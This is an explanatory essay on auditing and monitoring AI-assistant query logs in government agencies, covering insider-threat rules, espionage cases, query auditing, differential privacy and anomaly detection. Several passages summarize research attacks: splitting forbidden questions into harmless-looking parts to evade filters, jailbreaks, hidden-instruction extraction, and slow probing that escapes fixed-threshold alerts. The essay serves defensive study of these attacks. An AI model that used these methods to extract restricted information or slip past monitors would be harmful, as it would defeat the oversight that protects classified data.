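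Pistillo and colleagues are mainly worried about a model that leaks information or commits sabotage without being told to. They point out that most insider-threat rules don't cover such a model because they define an insider as a person. Their claim that its risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider seems too strong, since much of their evidence comes from staged tests, and they acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use. But their proposal to monitor agents continuously makes sense even if that claim is wrong, because an auditor needs the same record to find the person who gave an agent its instructions.

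### What US rules require agencies to record

The duty to monitor goes back to Executive Order 13587 of 2011. It required agencies to establish programs against insider threats, according to *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The White House followed with its *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). *GAO on Insider Threats*, from the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, reproduces the standard that agencies must have the technical capability to monitor user activity on all classified networks to detect signs of an insider threat. An ODNI table of the standards (2021) also lists signed agreements from all cleared employees, banners warning users that they may be monitored, and policies on who may see the results.

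Those standards leave open what an agency should capture. Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems, issued in 2014, sets more specific requirements for user activity monitoring, which means observing and recording what an individual does on a device that accesses government information. Agencies must be able to record keystrokes and the full content of applications, including email and chat, take screenshots, and follow a file even after someone renames or moves it. They must also be able to attribute the data to a specific user.

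The directive doesn't mention AI prompts, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them, because a prompt is a series of keystrokes and the assistant's answer appears on the screen. This kind of monitoring can miss anything that happens on the server. If the assistant fetches six reports and quotes from one, a recording of the user's screen contains only the quotation. Keystroke logging also misses the work of an agent that runs overnight, because the agent presses no keys.

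Control AU-3 in Special Publication 800-53, the catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or objects involved. These requirements cover perhaps half of the nine fields. The recorded outcome can be simply that a request succeeded, without the text of the answer. Under AU-2, each organization decides which types of event its system will log, so an agency can log logins and file access, leave out prompts, and still satisfy the control. AU-14, which provides for recording the content of a user's session, is not part of NIST's standard baselines.

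None of these rules mentions AI prompts, but an agency would have trouble arguing that it may ignore prompts on a classified network. The case for requiring agencies to monitor prompts is weaker on unclassified networks, such as the one that hosts GenAI.mil. The 2012 monitoring standard applies to classified networks, and STIG Viewer's reproduction of NIST's insider-threat control likewise refers to monitoring employees on "government-owned classified computers". Compilation from unclassified facts happens mostly outside classified networks, where the stricter duty doesn't apply.

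### Three cases in which the record existed

No public case has yet tested a log of AI queries in this way. The nearest evidence comes from people who searched classified databases. They mostly opened secret documents directly instead of piecing a secret together, but their cases still help show whether anyone reads a log.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. In his early years he used paper files. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he spent hours in a closed file room where nobody monitored access. After Moscow arrested two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI, a task force tried to identify who at the bureau had known about them, but document controls were so poor that it couldn't, and it investigated no one.

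By the late 1990s the FBI kept its case files in Automated Case Support (ACS), a computer system with an audit trail. While Hanssen was on loan to the State Department, he often searched ACS for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. In the spring of 1999 he came across the investigation of a Russian mole. He was the mole, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer. He also searched for the sites where he exchanged packages with the Russians. An auditor probably wouldn't have recognized those places, but could have matched his name and address against a staff list. Nobody did, because the FBI reviewed audit trails only after an allegation of wrongdoing. It identified him in late 2000 from information it had received about a mole.

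Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002) describes a separate review, which found that he used only his ordinary access rights to ACS. Poorly trained staff had copied material from restricted files into unrestricted ones.

Leandro Aragoncillo joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst in July 2004, and that September he began searching ACS for material on the Philippines to pass to current and former officials there. On November 5 a colleague walking past his desk saw the search terms "Philippines" and "corruption" on his screen. Their group worked on terrorism, and she reported the searches the same day. She recalled the security officer telling her that an audit log existed.

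The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) reports that he doubted there was a problem, because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and he assumed a guilty person would be more discreet. He walked through the office a couple of times and saw nothing unusual. In March 2005, immigration officials asked why Aragoncillo was intervening in the case of a former Philippine police official. The office now suspected that Aragoncillo had misused databases, but believed it needed approval from headquarters to run an audit. Headquarters treated the matter as ordinary misconduct.

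Someone first checked the log around the start of July, almost eight months after the colleague's report. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, an initial audit covered March 2005 and found that Aragoncillo, like Hanssen, had regularly searched for his own name. A wider audit, covering April 21 to July 7, found that he had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his work. The FBI opened an espionage investigation within a week of that audit and arrested him in September. The subject of the documents would have seemed odd for an analyst, but their number alone might not have. Even allowing for his leave during most of June, he averaged only about three per working day.

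Teixeira did computer support at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts and had a Top Secret clearance. One agency held logs of documents he had opened, and another could monitor certain searches, according to the arrest affidavit quoted in emptywheel's *The Investigation into Jack Teixeira* (2023). On April 6, 2023, when news of the leak broke, he searched classified intelligence for the word "leak". The FBI arrested him a week later. On April 17 an agent viewed an audit of his searches across an intelligence-community system. The audit, which the U.S. government attached to its motion, listed hundreds of searches, many about the war in Ukraine. The earliest result dated from February 26, 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion. He may well have started then, though the agent's declaration doesn't rule out that the records went back no further.

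People were also the first to notice Teixeira's behavior. According to memos that prosecutors released after his arrest, superiors warned him twice in the autumn of 2022 to stop digging into intelligence that his job didn't require. There is no public sign that anyone pulled his search history then, although the national monitoring standards were already ten years old.

Logs served well as evidence in the cases of Aragoncillo and Teixeira, but in all three cases nobody examined the searches while doing so could still have limited the damage. This sample is biased, however, because a leak that monitoring stopped early might never reach a court or a public report. The cases do support a simple reform. When someone reports a colleague's odd behavior, the colleague's log should be read the same day. Software that scores unusual behavior might have raised an alarm sooner, but the alarm would have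 helped only if someone had been required to respond to it.

### Is the log itself too dangerous to keep?

A complete log of an assistant on a classified network would contain answers drawn from every compartment the assistant can reach. It would also contain the questions, from which a foreign service could learn what American analysts don't know. This is a serious objection to keeping the whole log in one place, since a thief who reached it wouldn't need to reconstruct anything.

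An agency can limit what a single theft of its query logs would expose by keeping the text of prompts and answers in the compartment it came from. A central index then holds only the person, the time and the identifiers of the documents, and an auditor who sees something odd in the index requests the text from each compartment. Separate storage also makes compilation across compartments harder to spot, because nobody routinely compares the contents. Software inside each compartment could analyze the text and send out only a summary of the risk. That helps, but a summary detailed enough to connect two halves of a secret reveals something about both.

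Restricting access to monitoring results also matters because a spy who can search them can check whether anyone suspects him, as Hanssen demonstrated. The system should log auditors' searches too and send that record to a different office, because auditors also need monitoring.

An administrator may also try to alter the log. A common protection against this is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing even one letter gives a different fingerprint. The system computes the fingerprint of each entry from the entry's text together with the previous fingerprint:

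*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Someone who changes entry 500 must therefore recompute the fingerprint of every later entry. A capable administrator could do that, so the system regularly sends its latest fingerprint to a machine that another office controls. The recomputed chain won't match the fingerprints stored there. A hash chain can't reveal an entry that the system never wrote. To find missing entries, auditors have to compare the log with an independent record, such as the document server's own list of files it delivered.

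### The privacy of innocent users

Almost everyone in the log is innocent, and their questions can be embarrassing or politically useful to others. In February 2026 photographers captured a page headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History" among Attorney General Pam Bondi's papers at a congressional hearing. *DOJ logged members of Congress's search histories* (The Standing, 2026) reports that the page listed searches Representative Pramila Jayapal had made on Justice Department computers while reviewing files on Jeffrey Epstein. The department replied that it logs all searches on its systems to protect information about victims. That may justify keeping the log, but it doesn't explain why the attorney general needed one member's searches at a hearing.

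Government users have usually consented to monitoring. Teixeira's agreement stated that communications on the system "are not private", but it protected privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy from use in misconduct investigations. Privileged communications are harder to identify when an employee uses an AI assistant. If she asks a chatbot to help draft a letter to her lawyer, she is writing to a machine, and the log will store the draft with her routine work questions. Staff who worry about such logging may also stop asking useful questions.

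Restricting access to the log addresses much of the objection if the agency enforces the restriction. Auditors can work with code numbers instead of names, while a separate office keeps the list that matches numbers to names and releases a name only when two officials approve a written reason. Somebody would then have had to sign for the printout of Jayapal's searches. These rules make casual browsing harder, but they don't make users anonymous, because a person's questions often reveal their job.

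Retention limits also protect innocent people, since nobody can misuse a deleted record, but they help an adversary who works slowly. If the agencies in the Teixeira case had deleted their records after 90 days, the audit of April 17, 2023, would have reached back only to mid-January and missed almost eleven months of searches. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text of ordinary prompts after some months and keep the index of people, times and documents for several years. In the clerk's case, the index would still list the tide table, supply schedule, tug roster and pier bookings under one code number. If the agency also kept old versions of those files, an auditor could work out what they revealed together.

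## Auditing answers against what has already been disclosed

Database researchers have long studied how to check what the answers a person receives reveal in combination, which is usually called query auditing. Before the system answers a question, an auditing program checks whether the new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal a protected fact, and refuses the question if it would. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* calls this online auditing. In offline auditing, the program checks a stored log afterwards, so it can report a disclosure but not prevent it.

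Anomaly detection compares a person's behavior with a baseline, while query auditing checks whether the answers a person has received would together reveal a protected fact, regardless of behavior. An audit would flag the clerk whose four ordinary questions pin down a ship's sailing date, but not a spy who asked hundreds of strange questions and learned nothing protected. Auditing also works on a new employee's first day, before there is any baseline, but somebody has to define exactly which facts to protect.

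### How totals reveal a salary

Suppose a personnel database gives the total salary of any group but never the salary of one person. It reports that five people earn a total of $410,000 and that four of them earn a total of $330,000. Both answers follow the rule, but together they reveal that the fifth person earns $80,000.

Simple repairs, such as refusing any group that adds or removes just one person from an earlier group, don't keep individual salaries secret. The database would still give the totals for Ann and Ben, Ann and Carol, and Ben and Carol. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives twice Ann's salary. To catch this, an auditing program treats each answer as an equation and checks whether the equations together determine anyone's salary.

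Totals are one case of the inference problem, in which people deduce restricted values from values they are allowed to read. If pay follows a published scale, someone who can see a colleague's grade can look up her salary, even if the database blocks access to the salary column. According to *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a paper on such dependencies, existing defenses either refuse the revealing questions or protect only against exact reconstruction of the sensitive value. The paper proposes "full deniability", under which answers reveal nothing about the protected data. This standard suits classified information better, since a collector can often use a narrow range of dates even without the exact one, but a system that met it would have to withhold far more.

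### When a refusal gives the answer away

A database's refusal can also reveal a protected value, just as the assistant's refusal to discuss the 21st revealed the sailing date. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are three people's confidential risk scores, and a user has learned that the largest is 9. The user then asks for the larger of *a* and *b*. If that is also 9, the answer is safe, because *c* could be anything up to 9. If it is less than 9, the answer would show that *c* is 9, so the database refuses. A user who understands this rule can conclude from the refusal that *c* is 9.

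A refusal can also reveal information when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the program refuses any answer that would narrow a value to a range of about one unit. A user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the program refuses. The user now knows that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. The program then reports that the second and third values add up to 50, so the first two must be close to 0. The user now knows all three values to within about a unit, although the program answered only one question.

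Kenthapadi's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that earlier work overlooked this problem and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditing programs to expose a large share of the people in a database.

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) describes a solution called simulatable auditing. The program decides whether to refuse using only the questions so far and the answers already given, never the true answer to the new question. The user has the same information and could run the same program to predict a refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new. In the example, an earlier answer gave 9 as the largest of the three scores, and *c* could be that score. The program therefore refuses to give the larger of *a* and *b*, whatever the scores are.

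This makes the database less useful. If the three scores come independently from the same distribution, with no ties, *c* is the largest one time in three. The older program would refuse only in those cases, while the simulatable one refuses every time, even though two thirds of the answers would have been harmless. The order of questions also matters. A user who first asks for the larger of *a* and *b* gets an answer, but is refused if they then ask for the largest of all three, because a higher number would expose *c*. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, a 2014 paper, proposes another design that avoids leaking information through refusals and handles a mixture of totals, maximums and minimums.

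Another advantage of simulatable auditing for classified information is that the program doesn't need access to the secret. An agency could in principle use it on an unclassified network to protect a date classified Secret without storing the date there. The list of subjects to protect would still be sensitive.

### The cost of an exact audit

If salaries could be any number, a program could check whether a set of totals reveals anyone's salary by solving simultaneous equations, which is fast even for thousands of people. Yes-or-no facts are harder to check. Suppose a database records whether each person in an office has relatives abroad, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The total for Ann, Ben and Dan is 1, as are the totals for Ben and Carol and for Ann and Carol. If Carol were a 0, Ann and Ben would both be 1, and the first total would be at least 2. So Carol and Dan have relatives abroad,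 and Ann and Ben don't. A program that allowed values other than 0 and 1 would find infinitely many solutions and release all three totals.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2003 that auditing exact totals over data of this kind is coNP-complete (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008, *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*). No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and none exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A program can show that Ann's value is safe by producing two sets of values that fit every answer and differ on Ann, but to show that her value has leaked, it has to rule out every alternative. The problem stays hard even if every question covers three people and every answer is 1.

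Jonsson and Krokhin also identified every class of question for which an exact audit of data with finitely many possible values is feasible. They showed that the rest are coNP-complete if a conjecture about constraint problems holds, and Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk proved that conjecture in 2017. For some classes, it is easy to check whether the answers leave only one possible value but coNP-complete to check whether they leave two or fewer. An agency might reasonably want to count narrowing a secret to two values as a leak, but that stricter definition can make a quick check infeasible.

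These results describe the worst case for a program that must never make a mistake. An agency could instead accept one that sometimes refuses a safe question. Shmatikov gives a quick test of this kind for values of 0 or 1. If every person appears in exactly the same questions as someone with the opposite value, swapping their values would leave every answer unchanged, so nobody's value has leaked. Because the test uses the true values, its refusals may leak information about them.

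### Approximate answers can reveal almost everything

A database could also give slightly wrong answers. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how wrong the answers would have to be to protect the data. In their setting, a database holds one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, for each of *n* people. An attacker chooses groups of people and learns how many 1s each group contains, with an error of at most *E*.

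If the attacker can ask about every possible group, any set of guesses that fits all the answers is wrong about at most 4*E* people. The people whose bit is 1 but whom the attacker has marked 0 form one such group. Its true count is its size, and the attacker's guesses give a count of zero. Both counts must be within *E* of the database's answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. By the same reasoning, at most 2*E* people are wrongly marked 1.

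The attacker can't ask about all 2ⁿ possible groups, but a number of random groups proportional to *n* log² *n* is enough if the errors are small compared with √*n*. The attacker lets each unknown bit be any number from 0 to 1, uses linear programming, a standard technique, to find numbers that fit every answer, and rounds them. The share of bits this gets wrong shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. For 10,000 people √*n* is 100, so, roughly speaking, errors of five or ten would not stop someone who can ask enough questions.

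The theorem assumes a fixed table and an attacker who can choose the groups freely. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains that the attacker also starts with some information about the people in the table and uses it to define the groups. Even so, the theorem shows that many vague answers can add up to a precise one, so a system that makes its answers vague also has to limit how many it gives.

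### Disclosure budgets

Differential privacy offers a way to set that limit. It measures how much a system's output can depend on any one record. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ in a single record. A randomized system *M* is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The system usually provides this protection by adding random noise to each answer. One record can change a count by at most 1, and noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to hide that change. At ε = 0.1, a count would typically be off by about 10.

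The same inequality limits what an attacker can learn. One answer with ε = 0.1 can change the odds that a particular record is in the database by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. When the system gives several answers, their ε values add up, so an agency can set a maximum total and subtract each answer's ε from it. Fifty answers at 0.1 each sum to 5, which limits the change in the odds to a factor of e^5, or about 148.

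That bound still allows a large change in belief. Someone who initially puts the chance that the record is present at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) could end up at about 60% (odds of about 148 to 99). Most series of answers would reveal less than this maximum. But once a user has used up the budget, the system must either stop answering or start a new budget and let the total grow.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows about the other records, but its weakness for classified material is that it protects the contribution of one record, not a fact that many documents repeat. *Auditing Private Prediction*, which tests differential privacy for the answers of trained models, likewise defines it by comparing datasets that differ in one data point. Suppose 20 reports mention the date of a planned operation. Removing one does not hide the date, because the other 19 still give it. To protect the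 date, the guarantee has to cover all 20 reports at once, which multiplies ε by 20. The ε values of the 50 answers then sum to 100, and the bound on the odds becomes e^100, a 44-digit number.

An agency could treat the 20 reports as a group and add enough noise to hide the whole group. *How To Deal with Database Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) describes variants, such as dependent differential privacy, that estimate how strongly records are correlated and add noise to match. But somebody has to find the correlated documents first. Noise strong enough to hide a date that 20 reports agree on would also hide it from the planner who needs it.

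*Auditing Private Prediction* also found that models leaked significantly less to attackers who couldn't control the questions than to those who had full control. Anyone who types into an assistant has full control, so an agency should plan for the higher leakage.

### Premises that fail for language models

A database auditing program starts with a list of protected values, and an agency can't list a combination that no official has thought of yet. This is probably the hardest gap to close for compilation, because better software can't supply the missing entries.

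The program also needs each answer to have an exact meaning. A total can be written as an equation, but a language model might write that a patrol will "most likely" start "late in the month". That could rule out 20 days or none, depending on how far the reader trusts it, and the model may be wrong. The problem is worse when agents combine several sources. Tallam observes that a neural network whose behavior nobody has formally specified then combines them, and that the agents may choose their sources as they go. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved and recommends restricting which sources agents may combine and tracking which ones contributed to a result. One monitor Tallam cites, which tracks such dependencies, raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%, but it still depends on somebody having written the right policy.

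Text can also carry information unrelated to its meaning. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, told commercial models to keep a number secret and then gave them unrelated tasks. The models refused every direct request for the number, but a second program, trained on a model's outputs, could often recover short numbers from its harmless answers. The models tended to avoid the number they were protecting, and the models that avoided it more also leaked more. This is a modern version of the revealing refusal, and an audit that checks only the answers' meaning would miss it. The attack requires that the attacker know the number's length and that the model have been given a specific value to protect.

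Finally, the program needs an assumption about what the user already knows. Ann knows her own salary, so the total for her and Ben reveals Ben's to her, while an outsider could work out neither salary from it. Someone who can see the harbor from an office window likewise needs fewer answers to work out a sailing date. If the assumption is that users know nothing else, the program will miss these cases, and if it is that they know almost everything, the program will refuse most useful questions. Newer monitors that use a language model to judge a user's accumulated questions do not require these assumptions to be stated exactly, but they only approximate an audit.

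### Measuring what combined answers leak

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tried to define leakage in a way that suits language models. They call it impermissible information leakage, and measure how much more confident an attacker becomes in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If *p*₀ is the probability the attacker gives the correct answer beforehand and *p*₁ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

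*L* = *p*₁ × log₂(*p*₁/*p*₀)

with base 2 chosen here to give bits. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives about 0.03 in the first case and 2.85 in the second. An attacker who becomes confident in a wrong answer doesn't add to the score.

The weighting makes sense for a question with one useful answer, but it can understate partial leaks. In the ship example, the score is 4.91 when one possible day remains but only 1.95 when two remain.

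Glukhov and colleagues then proved a limit on the average leakage from several answers. If each answer leaks at most λ on its own, *k* answers together leak at most *k*λ plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero under some assumptions, such as when the answers are independent given what the attacker believes.

In compilation, however, that term can account for nearly all the leakage. Suppose one answer shows that a patrol starts three days after a fuel delivery, and another shows that the delivery is on the 18th. Each answer alone reveals almost nothing about when the patrol starts, so λ is close to zero. Together they reveal that it starts on the 21st. An agency that added up the leakage of separate answers would record almost none. The proof also assumes that the protective program has no access to earlier exchanges, because an attacker can always open a new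 conversation. On a classified network, where the log ties conversations to a named person, a program could use that history to do better.

Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a system that limits leakage by sometimes returning an empty answer at random. If the most revealing answer could leak 2 units and the limit is 0.1, the system gives its real answer 5% of the time. The empty answers reveal nothing, because chance decides when they appear. But honest users get only 5% of the usual value from the questions the system covers, and someone who asks the same question 20 times still has a 64% chance of getting at least one real answer. The paper proves more generally that any system that limits this leakage also limits what honest users can learn when their interests overlap with the forbidden subject.

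The experiments used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a larger model, and combined the replies. Filters screened both the questions and the answers. The researchers compared this method with a jailbreak in which the small model kept rewriting its prompt to get past the filters. An attack typically took six exchanges.

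| Attack | Small model | Biology leakage | Chemistry leakage | Flags per attack (biology, chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Jailbreak | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Splitting the question | Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Jailbreak | Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13, 0.58 |

Splitting the question leaked more information in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry was not statistically significant. It also set off the filters less often. The models are old and the knowledge was not a government secret, but the result is good evidence that checking exchanges one at a time misses this kind of attack. It doesn't show that a monitor could calculate the leakage score in a deployed system, because the researchers knew the correct answers and could read the small model's confidence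 before and after each attack. An agency can't read a user's confidence.

Later research has pursued the related idea of counting the bits that leak with each question. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) adds up the information that successive answers give about a company's secret, and notes that refusals can contribute to it. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn the count into a minimum number of questions. If a secret has *K* equally likely values, each answer leaks *I* bits, and the attacker accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the attacker needs at least

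*N* ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

questions. For a secret with 1,000 possible values, an error rate of 10% and a leak of 0.1 bits per answer, that comes to 80.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven models, using attacks that extracted hidden instructions, got past safety training or recovered text that a model was supposed to have forgotten. When an attack adapted to earlier replies, doubling the information leaked per reply roughly halved the number of questions the attack needed. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand questions, while those who also saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. An agency that wants to slow reconstruction therefore has a reason to hide the model's reasoning from users, though this makes answers harder for honest users to check.

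Using the formula to decide how many questions to allow would be risky. The researchers estimated the leakage with methods that give a lower bound, and an estimate that is too low makes the required number of questions look too high. The formula for *N* also assumes that the replies are independent once the secret is fixed. The answers about the fuel delivery and the patrol violate that assumption, and together they reveal the date in two questions.

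## Finding users whose queries are unusual

Anomaly detection needs only a baseline of what a user or similar people normally do and, unlike query auditing, does not need a list of protected facts. An anomaly is behavior that would be improbable if the baseline still described the user.

To make this exact, an analyst chooses an anomaly score *S* that rises as behavior gets stranger. For observed behavior *x*, the analyst works out how often behavior *X*, drawn at random from the baseline, would score at least as high:

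*p* = Pr[*S*(*X*) ≥ *S*(*x*)]

The behavior is an anomaly if *p* falls below a preset limit, such as 0.001. If the baseline is accurate, that limit is also the false-alarm rate, so the monitor flags about one in every thousand weeks of innocent use. Real baselines are never quite accurate, and innocent people tend to do odd things more often than the model predicts.

This definition does not depend on whether the user is doing anything wrong, so an anomaly score can at best help an investigator decide whose log to read first. When the navy assigns the planner to arrange the ship's escort, she may suddenly ask 50 questions a week about tides, tugs and piers. Her log then looks nothing like last month's, even though she is doing her job. The collector who asks four short questions over a month produces a log like anyone else's. If he works in the port office, he could ask many more without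 departing from his baseline.

### From a log to a score

The first step is to choose features, numbers that a program can compute from the log for each user and week. Common ones are the number of questions, their timing and topics, the documents the system fetched, the number of refusals, and the distance between the questions and the user's assigned work. Counting refusals, for example, could expose someone who tries one sailing date after another until the assistant declines to answer.

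To compare topics, the program uses a language model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Similar texts get similar lists. "When are the tugs back?" and "harbor towing availability" share no words, but their embeddings should be close. The program can also embed a description of the user's task and measure how far each question is from it. If the description is as vague as "logistics support", the distance won't mean much.

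The next step is to build a personal baseline from each user's past prompts and a peer-group baseline from the prompts of people with similar work. Many GenAI.mil users have probably typed too few prompts for a personal baseline. Peer groups provide more data and cover new employees, but somebody has to decide which users do similar work.

A baseline also has to account for when activity normally happens. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detectors on a simulated company of 200 people, modeled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Baselines that did not include the hour of the day raised alerts about routine nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 attacks that copied unusual amounts of data. Baselines that included it found 29 of 39 attacks of this general type without adding false alarms, though Canale wrote them after seeing which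 attacks the earlier ones had missed.

The program then scores each user's week against the baselines and compares the score with a threshold. An agency can set the threshold from the probability *p* or from the number of cases its analysts have time to read. The agency has to update the baselines as people change jobs, but these updates also make a spy's gradual change in behavior look normal.

### One clerk's week against three baselines

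Suppose a supply clerk asks the base's assistant 44 questions in a week. The table uses invented numbers to compare her week with three possible baselines. Each entry gives an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much the value usually varies. The figure in parentheses is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which her week is above the average.

| Feature | Her week | Her own past | Supply clerks | Port schedulers |
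|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 44 | 40 ± 8 (0.5) | 36 ± 8 (1) | 50 ± 12 (−0.5) |
| Asked outside office hours | 3 | 2 ± 2 (0.5) | 2 ± 2 (0.5) | 5 ± 4 (−0.5) |
| Port documents fetched | 12 | 2 ± 2 (5) | 3 ± 3 (3) | 14 ± 4 (−0.5) |
| Refusals | 1 | 0.2 ± 0.4 (2) | 0.4 ± 0.6 (1) | 0.4 ± 0.6 (1) |
| **Anomaly score** | | **29.5** | **11.25** | **1** |

The anomaly score is the sum of the squared z-scores, ignoring negative ones so that a week's leave doesn't raise the score. If the threshold is 10, the monitor flags the supply clerk when it compares her with her own past or with other supply clerks, but not when it compares her with port schedulers.

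Perhaps she is covering for a port scheduler who is on leave. If the personnel records show this, the monitor can compare her with the right peer group and avoid flagging her. If nobody has updated them, she may face an investigation for doing legitimate work. But if she is a spy who volunteered to cover in order to see the port's documents, the updated records will make her queries look normal.

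A very broad peer group can hide her too. If all staff at the base average 5 port documents a week with a standard deviation of 10, her 12 documents give a z-score of only 0.7.

The clerk who likes ships would probably go undetected under all of these baselines. None of his four questions fetched more than two documents, and he asked them about eight days apart. Even against a personal baseline like hers, two extra port documents in a week would add only 1 to his score.

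Canale's system combines signals differently, by updating a running risk *r* for each person whenever a detector raises a signal of weight *w*:

*r* ← 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

A signal of 0.4 followed by one of 0.5 brings the risk to 0.7, which is enough to alert an analyst. Signals from detectors that go off constantly get less weight. Strengthening that discount cut false positives from 290 a day to 30, while the system still found 62% of the attacks. The risk also halves every six hours in the standard setup. When Canale lengthened this half-life from one hour to 24 hours, false positives rose from 9.7 a day to 120. A half-life long enough to connect questions asked eight days apart would presumably cause many more.

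### Fixed rules and learned models

A fixed rule flags everyone who does one specified thing. For example, a rule that flagged FBI staff who searched the case files for their own names could have drawn attention to Hanssen or Aragoncillo, but it would also have flagged every colleague who did so out of curiosity. Fixed rules need no training data, and an investigator can explain them to the people they flag.

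Elastic's June 2026 rule, *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, raises an alert when one account on Amazon's service for running AI models makes at least 500 successful calls to one model within an hour. It is meant to catch membership tests, which need hundreds or thousands of similar, harmless-looking queries. The rule works from a log that doesn't contain the prompts, so it can only count calls.

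Elastic acknowledges that a fixed threshold "only catches the loud variant" and that slow probing, or probing spread over several accounts, will evade it. It also recommends learned baselines for each account. Maricato's extraction attack generated 32 continuations of each opening passage, so it could try 15 passages an hour with 480 calls and stay under the limit. An agent doing a large legitimate job might exceed the limit.

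Learned baselines, which should catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for, found only 7% of attacks on their own in Canale's simulation when limited to ten false positives a day. Rules with exceptions for known harmless behavior found 52%, and combining those rules with the baselines raised this to 63%. Against ten types of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, the tuned rules' detection rate fell from 85% to 22%. The best combination, which also linked signals about connected people and devices, fell from 97% to 30%. It took some of its signals from the tuned rules, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of learning, but adding learned baselines did not solve the problem of new attacks.

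*Leveraging Large Language Models for SQL Behavior-Based Database Intrusion Detection* (Shlezinger, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) uses data closer to an assistant's query log. It describes a two-stage method for monitoring queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

The first stage looks for queries that are out of scope, meaning unlike those the database's users normally ask. A small language model turns each query into an embedding of 768 numbers, and three programs score how far it lies from the normal ones. The system averages the scores and flags queries above a threshold learned during a period assumed to be free of misuse. This should work well against an outsider with a stolen password who doesn't know what ordinary queries look like.

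The second stage looks for in-scope misuse, meaning queries that are normal for the database but not for the person who wrote them. A classifier predicts which user or job group wrote each query. The system flags the query if the prediction is wrong, or if it is right but its confidence is below that user's threshold. In one example, a user's threshold was 0.868, the lowest confidence among the test queries that the classifier had correctly attributed to that user. One odd but innocent query in that test set would lower the threshold and make the user harder to flag.

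On long queries, the best classifier in the second stage reached a precision of 0.97 and a detection rate of 0.98. With the smallest training set, its precision was 0.58 and its detection rate was 0.65. The queries came from a simulated office and a test installation of customer-management software, each with three user groups. Real jobs on a base overlap much more than human resources and database administration do. For the first stage, Shlezinger and colleagues show graphs in which the abnormal queries stand out, but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

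The second stage is more relevant to need-to-know because it could flag a supply clerk who asks the kind of questions a port scheduler would ask, although it could not detect a port scheduler who asks them on behalf of a foreign intelligence service.

### Detectors tested on invented employees

Organizations rarely publish records of their own insiders, so researchers mostly use data that CERT, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, generated for an imaginary company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one widely used version contains 32.8 million logged activities by 1,000 employees from January 2010 to June 2011. Experts inserted 7,316 malicious activities by hand, spread among 70 of the employees. Insider threats therefore make up 7% of the staff, presumably a far larger share than in any real agency.

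Detectors often do extremely well on this data. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on a later version of the CERT data and got an average F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number, with 1 being perfect.

A detector can score well on other common measures and still overwhelm an analyst with false alerts. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) notes that studies of CERT often report ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious item above a random innocent one. If a detector with a high ROC-AUC wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 32.8 million activities, it would produce about 60 false alerts a day.

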